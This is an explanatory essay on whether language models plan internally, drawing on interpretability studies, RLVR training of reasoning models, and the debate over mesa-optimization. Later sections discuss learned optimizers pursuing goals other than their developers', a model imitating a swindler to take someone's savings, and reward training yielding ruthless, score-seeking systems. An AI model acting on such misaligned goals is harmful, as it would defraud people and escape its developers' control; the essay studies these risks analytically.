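The best-supported conclusion is that language models can commit to a target that then influences the words before it. The target is usually one word or a short phrase away, and Haiku's planned rhymes are the clearest examples of planning further ahead. This counts as planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but it is internal search only if the model also compares where different targets would lead.

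A poet deciding between "rabbit" and "habit" might imagine a line ending in each and keep the better one. Haiku had both words active at the line break, and when researchers suppressed one, it wrote the other, so it represented alternatives. But nobody has shown that it chose "rabbit" because of the line that word would make possible. The carrot in the first line may have been enough to favour "rabbit" by association. An amortised policy could choose a likely target and then write towards it.

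On the pyramid problem, the version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction training had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. The model followed the wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to the right answer. The two targets competed, but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that the model had computed the result of either formula.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues designed puzzles with two correct paths and one wrong one. When a model had found one correct path, its earlier activations contained more information about the other correct path than about the wrong one. The ratio was 7.6 for short paths and about 1.5 for long ones under ordinary next-token training. The model had apparently represented a path it didn't use. However, both correct paths had the same length and reached the same goal, so neither led to a better result.

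The Sokoban experiments went further than the language-model studies, because researchers could watch two routes compete and change which one the network chose. A similar test in a language model would need a choice between two targets with different consequences. Researchers would change the model's representation of one consequence, leave the target unchanged, and see whether the model switched targets. None of the language-model studies tried this. Most looked for a single planned word, and a model has little reason to compare outcomes several steps ahead when writing a couplet. The lack of evidence for such comparisons is therefore only weak evidence that models never make them.

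### Base models and larger models

Haiku and the Qwen-3 models in the main tests had received training after pretraining, so the planning could have come from that stage. Base models are therefore a better test of the argument from copying.

Tests of base models suggest that pretraining is enough for short plans. The base versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better than the finished models at choosing between "a" and "an". None of the base models reliably used "is" when choosing between "is" and "are", although they could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary text, while arithmetic is a focus of later training.

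Maar and colleagues could also steer the rhymes of base models, and in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B they could do so at the line break as well. Instruction-trained versions rhymed more consistently and generally scored higher on the measures of planning. In the programming tests, the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 problems on which the instruction-trained version had improvised, but only seven of the 13 on which that version had planned. The base version often planned too, but sometimes towards the wrong token. The comparison favours the instruction-trained version because the researchers selected problems that version could solve, but the results still suggest that later training improves an ability that pretraining has already produced.

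These models are all smaller or older than the best current ones. The largest has 70 billion weights, and Haiku was a lightweight model even in 2024. Within a family, larger models usually planned more, so models larger than these may well plan further ahead. But size isn't the only factor. Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme at the line break, while a Llama model more than twice as large did not. Ma and Rui don't know what explains the difference.

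## What reinforcement learning adds after imitation

Most of the models in the rhyming experiments prepared no more than a short phrase in their activations. A model that writes a chain of thought before answering can plan much further ahead, because it can try out possible steps in the text.

### Searching on the page

Suppose a Countdown puzzle has the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, the target is 32, and the solver has to use every number once. A model might write:

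- 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but that leaves out the 30.
- 30 + 4 = 34, which is 2 too high, and 25 and 3 don't make 2.
- 32 is 8 × 4, so 25, 30 and 3 would have to make 8.
- 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8, so (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

The model proposes a sum, checks it, backs up, tries another, and then works backwards from the target. Each line needs only a little arithmetic, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning give the model 1,000 forward passes in a row instead of one.

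A model can also spend more of these passes on harder problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for easy competition maths problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

Sampling many separate answers is a poor substitute for a long chain of thought. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised this only to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. Other differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but a model that starts afresh can't use what went wrong in its previous attempt.

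A model can search in the text it writes without searching internally in any single forward pass. This counts as planning if the written comparison determines the model's answer, which it did not in the maze networks that learned from swapped traces.

### Reward for a right answer

People seldom write down their dead ends, so a base model has few complete searches to copy. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, is the best-known case because its developers applied this training directly to a base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Each training step went as follows:

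1. The model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning first.
2. A program scored each answer for a correct result and for following the requested format. It ignored the quality of the reasoning.
3. The training algorithm compared each answer with the other answers to the same question.
4. It adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

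For the comparison, the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An answer's advantage applies equally to all its tokens, including those in dead ends. Backtracking therefore becomes more common if answers that contain it are right more often. If all 16 answers are wrong, they have the same score, so the model learns nothing from the question.

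R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step in its reasoning.

The base model's pretraining data contained plenty of human reasoning, although Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that developed without human examples. They acknowledge that the 14.8 trillion tokens included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, they also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. So a model can improve this way without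 another reasoning model's traces, though Qwen2-Math had been trained on human mathematics.

The base model also had to be good enough for reinforcement learning to help. In early attempts with two smaller models, one with 7 billion weights, Guo and colleagues got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

The reward contains little information. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers, so the model got at most 5.3 million bits from learning which were right. That is far less than it could learn from trillions of tokens, which suggests that reward mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. But so little information could still be enough to learn to search, because a programmer can write a simple search procedure in a few thousand bits.

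### Two models and one number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much the gains from reinforcement learning depend on habits a model already has. They trained two models with 3 billion weights, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after about 30 steps Qwen began to write much longer answers and get more of them right. Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

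The researchers looked for four habits in the models' writing: checking a result, backtracking from a failing approach, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Before the training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which rarely backtracked, so a larger model doesn't necessarily have these habits.

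To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sample solutions that used them, and trained Llama on these before the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. In a control, they replaced the reasoning with meaningless placeholder tokens of the same length. Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help.

Llama improved just as much when every sample solution reached a wrong answer, as long as the solutions showed the habits. It had copied the habits from the samples, and it then learned from the reward to use them to get right answers. When the samples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

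Web text could also supply the habits. Gandhi and colleagues pretrained Llama further on mathematical web pages filtered to contain more of these habits, and it again matched Qwen. This supports the argument from copying, but also suggests that unfiltered text had not taught Llama enough. They conclude that reward can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some successful answers.

The measure covers only what the models wrote. Early in training, Qwen would write that a product was too high before trying another. Later it listed attempts without comment until it reached the target. It must still have had some way to recognise the right answer, but that check no longer appeared in the text.

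### Counting attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, a base model should solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten test problems on any one attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5% on average and the trained model 72%. With 100 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the base model scores over 99% on average and the trained model only 80%. Training has made the model much more likely to succeed on a single attempt but reduced the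 range of problems it can solve.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows how one model with 7 billion weights scored on new maths problems as its training progressed.

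| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. The version trained further with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. Lucky guesses could inflate these counts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution.

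One of its solutions shows how much searching a base model can do, including checking its work and backtracking, without having been rewarded for reasoning. The problem was to find how many of a town's 900 residents own four particular things. The model set up an equation and got a negative number of people. It wrote that there must be an error and started again, but reached the impossible result that 900 equals 1,924. It then tried a third approach and found the right answer, 73. The researchers chose this example from 2,048 attempts, so it is little evidence of how often the model works this way.

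Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers were using it, did not create new reasoning abilities. Imitation did better in their comparison. A model trained on R1's written reasoning, a method called distillation, scored well above its base model however many attempts both had. Guo and colleagues got 47.0% on the AIME from a 32-billion-weight model after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6%, with less computation, from one that had only learned from R1's answers. But R1 had learned partly from reward, so its students may have copied methods that reinforcement learning had found. Those methods could also have come from R1's much larger base model, and these comparisons can't separate the two explanations.

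Pass@k is also a weak test of ability. A model that solves a puzzle once in 1,000 attempts can't rely on that ability unless someone picks out the right answer. Yue and colleagues themselves note that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof. Pass@k shows whether a model can produce a right answer in k attempts, but not whether it can find one by comparing options.

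### Longer training

The run in the table lasted 450 steps and used about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. Some researchers replied that longer training does produce new abilities. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a model called ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, with the model it started from. One task was to colour the points of a graph so that no two joined points share a colour.

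On graphs with 15 points, the starting model succeeded 10% of the time on its first attempt and solved every problem within 512 attempts. ProRL solved them all on the first attempt, which fits Yue and colleagues' account. On graphs with 20 points, ProRL scored 88% with one attempt and 98% with two, while the starting model scored 0% with either. *The Invisible Leash* classes this as an expansion of what the model can do, but also documents tasks on which training narrowed what it can do.

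*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training concentrates on answers that already do well, which can narrow the model's range of answers, but that with longer training the model may start to explore less likely answers and gain new abilities.

The combination lock suggests another way to reconcile the results. Raising the chance of getting each move right from 50% to 90% made a 20-move lock feasible to open. On a five-step problem, the same change would seem only to make a model more reliable, because the untrained model would already succeed on about 3% of attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 1,000. Training can therefore seem to create a new ability on long problems but not on short ones, even though the change at each step is the same.

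*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses theory and experiments to argue similarly that getting better at simple subtasks lets a model build complex solutions that its base model lacked. Whether this real gain in ability is also a gain in planning depends on what the subtasks are. Making fewer mistakes helps a model carry out a long plan, but if it also gets better at noticing dead ends and choosing what to try next, it can find plans that it could not find before.

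### Skills and when to use them

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues looked inside the models for the source of the improvement by trying to rebuild a trained model's ability from its base model. They grouped the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a pattern they could add to the base model's activations to push it towards writing that type of sentence.

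They then let the base model write the answers while the trained model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activations determined which pattern to add. The trained model therefore controlled when patterns were added, but the base model had to do the reasoning.

For models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the method closed about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models. In the largest pair, at 32 billion weights, the base model's accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the trained model's 97.2%. This required adjusting only about 5–12% of the tokens. Adding randomly chosen types of reasoning instead closed only 20–28% of the gap, so it mattered which skill the model used at each point.

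The same method closed only about 11% of the gap for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their method may be worse at capturing what distilled models learn.

This result implies that the individual skills come from imitation, but deciding when to check a step or drop an approach is also a large part of searching well. For the larger models, the method also explains less of the gap on harder problems. With the 32-billion-weight pair, it closed 94% of the gap on the school problems but only about 60% on a set of competition problems. The remaining gap could reflect new skills, or timing too fine for a handful of patterns to reproduce.

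*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a pattern linked to backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding the pattern to a version of the model that had learned to reason made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. Pretraining had produced this representation, and later training had connected it to backtracking.

### The dispute in 2026

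Work from 2026 has narrowed the dispute without settling it. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models change in nearly a straight line during reinforcement learning, mostly by strengthening kinds of reasoning that became dominant early on, which supports the view that reward brings out existing abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that, in arithmetic, this training changes which outputs the model favours but not how it represents errors in its reasoning.

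*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers evidence that reinforcement learning can build new behaviours. Most of the features linked to reasoning were already present in the base model and became stronger during training, but 13 had no measurable link to reasoning at the start and a clear one by the end. The study describes these 13 as new behaviours built from scratch, but they might be existing features that took on a new role, like the backtracking pattern.

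A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved but describes some agreement on when each effect appears. Reward makes the base model more reliable at tasks where it already succeeds fairly often, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that models can learn to combine skills from pretraining, but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

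Most of these findings come from models much smaller than the best commercial ones, so they are weak evidence about what far longer training does to a far better base model.

### Planning without a demonstrator

To show that reward produced planning that imitation did not supply, researchers would need to train a model on text that contains no examples of the planning method. For instance, they could remove every passage in which a writer backs out of a mistake, pretrain a model on the rest, and reward it only for right answers. If the model then learned to back up, and editing what it had written about a dead end changed what it tried next, that part of planning would have come from reward. None of the language model studies above did this. The closest is the test of the unprimed Llama, which had few of the four habits and gained hardly any from 250 steps of reward. That was a short run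 with a small model, so it doesn't show that longer training would fail.

A stricter test would start from random weights, without pretraining, and R1-Zero's method would almost certainly fail it. A network choosing tokens at random would practically never write a right answer, so all 16 answers to every question would score zero and the weights would never change. Yue and colleagues likewise consider it nearly impossible to find the reward from scratch among so many possible outputs. The 2026 review also reports a formal result that methods of this kind can't improve a model that never produces a right answer.

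Including easier problems in training can help reinforcement learning succeed, at least for a very simple network. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studied one-layer transformers that had to follow a chain of links through a graph, a task they could not solve without writing intermediate steps. It proved that a network rewarded only for its final answer would learn to write out the path one point at a time, and could then handle longer chains than those in training. Learning was feasible only if the training included enough short chains, where a right answer was easier to reach.

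The network in that proof learned to write useful intermediate steps without a demonstrator, but following a chain doesn't require comparing possible futures. The Sokoban agents did learn to compare routes from reward alone, but in a small world with no language. Nobody appears to have trained a language model to plan in words from random weights using reward alone.

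## What the argument implies about whether training produces internal planners

Some people argue that because evolution seldom produced planners, gradient descent will seldom produce them either, and trained networks will mostly be collections of heuristics. In one online discussion, Byrnes and others debated what AI training might produce, given that evolution produced humans but arguably far more bacteria and trees.

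The argument from copying weakens this inference. A bacterium gains nothing by predicting what a planner will write next, but a language model in pretraining does. Suppose p is the chance that selecting on outcomes alone produces a planner in one training run, and c is the chance that imitating human text does. If the two are independent, the chance of getting a planner by at least one route is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

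Suppose the chance p that trial and error finds planning is one in a million. If there is nobody to copy, the chance c that imitation produces planning is zero, so the overall chance is also one in a million. If c is 30%, the overall chance is 30.00007%, and making p a billion times smaller would lower it by less than 0.0001 percentage points. The difficulty of finding planning by trial and error therefore matters only if imitation almost never works.

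The two chances aren't independent, because whatever made planning hard to evolve could also make it hard to copy. Suppose planning needs either simple machinery, which imitation would copy half the time, or intricate machinery, which it would copy a tenth of the time. If both are equally likely, c is 30%. Learning for certain that the machinery is intricate would lower c to 10%, a threefold drop, while p might fall by a factor of a million. Selection effects also make it hard to tell from the evolutionary record how intricate the machinery is.

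The 30% figure is only an illustration. A network can copy a planner's choices without planning, so the calculation gives no reason to think that c is high.

The evolutionary evidence still bears on training that has no planner to copy. The clearest case is a network that starts from random weights and learns only from rewards, although the Sokoban agents learned to plan this way in a small world with a helpful design. The evidence also bears on planning that people can't put into words, such as choosing where to step on a rocky path, and on planning that no author has ever managed. If a base model almost never produces a useful line of thought, reinforcement learning has to find it through outcomes, much as evolution would.

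### Is training like evolution?

People also disagree more broadly about whether evolution can tell us anything about AI training. This dispute concerns the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical jump in AI abilities across many fields at once that outpaces existing safety methods. People who expect this jump often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously and very quickly by evolutionary standards.

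Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this jump had a cause that does not apply to AI. In his account, evolution shaped how animals' brains learn, but nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. At two brain updates a second, a person makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one. Human culture allowed some of that learning to survive. Pope calculated that even if culture passes on only one part in 10,000, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers already keep what a network learns, so he saw no similar body of lost learning that could be recovered to produce a sudden jump.

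Pope concluded that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. To repeat what happened to humans, he wrote, developers would have to build an inner learner on purpose, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He considered this an obviously dangerous design.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison. He imagined a different history, in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people tried hard to spread their genes. He argued that anyone who saw that history would be less worried about AI, so our actual history must be some evidence for worry.

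Mowshowitz is right that a disanalogy weakens evidence without eliminating it. But his imagined history is about how fast abilities grow and what goals a learner ends up with, so it has little bearing on how often training produces a planner.

Mowshowitz's reply to Pope's first condition is more relevant. He doubted that it matters whether developers build an inner optimizer on purpose, and thought that GPT-4 presumably already simulated some in order to predict people who pursue goals. This is the argument from copying, and it doesn't need the analogy with evolution. But he offered no evidence from inside GPT-4. Later studies of smaller language models found that a target later in the text can shape the words a model writes before it, but did not show the models comparing where different targets would lead.

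Training on long chains of thought makes the analogy somewhat closer. R1 wrote thousands of tokens before it received a score, a little like an animal that makes many decisions before it leaves offspring or fails to. But unlike a newborn animal, R1 started each problem with what it had learned from human text and earlier problems.

### When search pays

A trained planner may also be a mesa-optimizer, the term *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced for a trained model that runs its own search. The definition depends on what happens inside the model, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system is one. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do so.

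Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would favour such a system. They measured the work of selecting good behaviour in bits. Training has P bits to spend across N kinds of task, each of which needs its own approach. It can spend them all on tuning heuristics, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search that supplies x bits whenever it runs. Each task then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training provides 1,000 bits, and building a search that supplies 20 bits for each kind of task uses 600 of them. With ten kinds of task, heuristics alone provide 100 bits for each kind, while search plus tuning with the remaining 400 bits provides 60. With 1,000 kinds, heuristics alone provide one bit for each, while search plus tuning provides 20.4. In this example, search plus tuning provides more bits per task than heuristics alone once there are more than 30 kinds of task.

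Human text covers an enormous range of tasks, so Hubinger and colleagues' model seems to favour search. But they call it a toy model with questionable assumptions, and one of these, that each task needs a completely separate approach, fits text poorly. One heuristic, such as "start with whatever takes longest", can serve thousands of recipes, itineraries and repair manuals.

Their other conditions point in different directions for a language model.

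| Condition | Effect on the chance of a mesa-optimizer | Pretraining on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure towards compact solutions | Raises it, because a general search can be shorter than a list of answers | Present, since the weights can't store all the text |
| Humans to predict | Raises it | People wrote most of the text |
| Ability to save intermediate results | Raises it | Limited within a forward pass, much greater in a chain of thought |
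| Little time to compute each answer | Lowers it, because ready-made heuristics are faster | Present, since the number of layers is fixed |
| Indirect control, as genes have over brains | Raises it by forcing compression | Absent, since gradient descent sets each weight directly |
| A route of small improvements | Necessary for gradient descent | Depends on the mix of easy and hard examples |

The fifth condition makes planners less likely in networks than in animals. The second makes them more likely, because pretraining consists almost entirely of predicting what planners write, and evolution didn't train the first planners to predict other planners. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that predicting people might require a process like human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another. They also thought that a system able to reason about optimisation could probably reuse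 that machinery to do its own optimising. They wrote this more than three years before ChatGPT, presented it as one factor among many, and ran no experiments to test it.

### Planning for someone else's goal

Suppose a network predicting the driver's diary compares routes, and gives "ring road" a low probability because that route would make her late. It is then searching over routes and scoring them by arrival time. But training corrected it only when it was wrong about what she wrote. If the next document is by a cyclist who hates hills, the same machinery has to score routes by steepness.

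On one view, such a network has no goal of its own. It plans because planning helps it predict, and it uses the driver's wish to be on time as a fact about her, like her handwriting. Proponents of this view sometimes call this "mesa-induction" instead of mesa-optimization. They can accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares a rhyme in advance and still hold that it does so only to get the next words right.

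The opposing view is that a network can't imitate agents this well without gaining much of their agency. Once a model's predictions are used as actions, it matters little that the model learned to plan in order to predict. If somebody connects the diary network to a car, the car takes the route that gets the driver to work on time. Whether or not it really wants the money, a model that imitates a swindler well enough can take someone's savings.

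These views conflict less if we separate two kinds of goal-directedness. A system may pursue one fixed goal in every situation, or it may be able to pursue whatever goal the situation supplies. Imitation leads most naturally to the second, because the people who wrote the training text want different things. A network trained this way could satisfy Hubinger and colleagues' definition when it predicts the driver, by searching for routes that score well on an objective it represents, but that objective would change with the document.

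Their main worry was a system with a stable goal that differs from the one its developers intended. A base model seems less likely to have one than a model trained further to play a single character or to finish projects that take weeks. Long projects favour stable goals because a researcher who changes her aim every hour finishes very little. None of the experiments on the internals of language models described above tested for goals that last for weeks.

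### Whose goals does a copy have?

The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* argues that this partly fails for systems that learn by imitation, because human actions are useful to copy only to the extent that they already serve human values. A network that learns to cook from recipes also learns to make food that people want to eat. Byrnes similarly argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that models that imitate people aren't ruthless by default, because most people aren't.

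This is some comfort, but human text also includes the plans of fraudsters, torturers and fictional villains, and a base model has to predict them too. One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that much of history looks ruthless, and that even nice, clever people often aren't very nice. The goals the model adopts therefore depend on the prompt and later training.

A copy may also get a goal slightly wrong. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek red things instead of doors, and the mistake would show when it later meets blue doors and red furniture. Imitation leaves similar ambiguities. If every commuter in the training text went to work and also stopped at the same bakery, a network could learn to plan with the bakery as its goal instead of work.

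Evolution selected for having offspring, but the brains it produced pursued things that usually led to offspring, such as sex, and people now use contraception. A planner copied from human text would have goals that differ from its training objective for a simpler reason. If a network copied the planning of someone driving to work, for example, the copied goal would be to get to work, not to predict text. So the mismatch between humans and evolution can't show how well a network will copy the driver's goal. It is a better guide to what may happen in later training on rewards, where the model could learn to seek whatever usually earned a high score.

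### Can a copy go far beyond its teachers?

If a copied planner can never do much better than people, imitation is less risky but also less promising. Tailcalled put this limit slightly above human level. The post's theoretical argument for it rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method works better than others across all possible worlds. An ability is useful because it fits the world we live in, so someone or something has to find out what works here, and an imitator relies on what the people it copies have found out.

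Byrnes argues that either language models will keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and never go far beyond human knowledge, or developers will find a way to make them learn from consequences. He thinks superintelligence requires learning from consequences, and that this will make models ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes defended the claim in the comments with a thought experiment. Suppose millions of language models were sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Would they produce new sciences and technologies, as people have since 30,000 BC without anyone handing them training data? Byrnes thinks current models could not. They would need to change their weights to absorb whole new fields, and something would have to determine which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build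 up over the centuries. He concludes that the ideas have to be tested for whether they work, and that the influence of the original human text would fade as those tests accumulated.

Victor Levoso, the first critic in the thread, replied that this describes bad imitation, not a limit of imitation. People invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people could invent it too. He wondered whether models could copy how people invent things, perhaps with extensive notes. But he leaned towards thinking that reinforcement learning and better memory would be needed, and that developers would probably make the models ruthless by accident.

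Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. To show why notes aren't enough, he imagined people from before linear algebra existed trying to invent it in a relay. Each person works for one hour, then leaves notes for the next. However good the notes are, nobody has time to learn the ideas well enough to add to them.

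In a follow-up post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes applies this to a network whose weights no longer change. He argues that in each forward pass, the network would have to build an understanding of matrices and then of eigenvectors, which depend on them, and that it would run out of layers. A commenter replied that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. Another pointed to new methods that turn a document almost instantly into a small change to the weights. Byrnes doubted that these methods amount to the kind of learning he means.

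He also proposed training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, giving it a textbook on the subject, and asking it questions that go beyond the book. He was confident that the model would fail this test, but said that nobody had tried it.

The sealed-box argument's claim that new ideas need some test seems more convincing than its claim that the test has to make a model ruthless. A proof checker, for example, selects ideas by whether they work, and it doesn't reward lying or theft. One of Byrnes's critics added that people also learn from observations that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes answered that surprise can correct beliefs but can't show anyone what to do in unfamiliar situations.

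The disagreement about planning is over how much a model copies when it imitates people. Human inventors try things out and keep what works. A model that copied this process along with its results could do its own selection internally, while one that copied only the results would need another source of selection.

### The discoveries of 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant field. This later evidence about the ceiling fits tailcalled's picture of a model that goes a little beyond people by learning from the best in every subject.

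The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fits it less well. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximation is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) as one of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. He writes that his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper horribly written but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a crazy recursive construction.

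Another result contradicted what many experts believed. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes roughly n to the power ω steps, and Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω is 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he describes OpenAI's proof that ω is exactly 9/4. A model that repeated the most common expert opinion would have answered 2. Cancelling out separate mistakes, as the chess networks did, doesn't help when most of the teachers make the same mistake.

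These results show that systems that begin with imitation can surpass humans, but not that imitation alone is enough. OpenAI also trains its models with reinforcement learning, and proofs suit that training because a program can check them. The system may also have tried and discarded many approaches before it found one that worked. Either process could have supplied the selection by consequences that tailcalled and Byrnes consider essential. A fairer test of imitation would give the same problems to a base model with no further training and no program to check its attempts.

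The results do make it harder to hold two of Byrnes's claims together. He attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitation, and he says that imitation can't take them far beyond human knowledge. In the follow-up post, he supported the second claim by noting that mathematicians seemed to agree that models hadn't produced useful new concepts. The strange new code looks like such a concept, although hardly anyone had understood the proof when Aaronson wrote about it. If imitation produced the code, it can take models further than Byrnes thought, and if reinforcement learning did, it adds more than he allows. He could still reply that a new construction in an established field is a small step compared with building centuries of new fields on one another without human help, as the sealed box would require.
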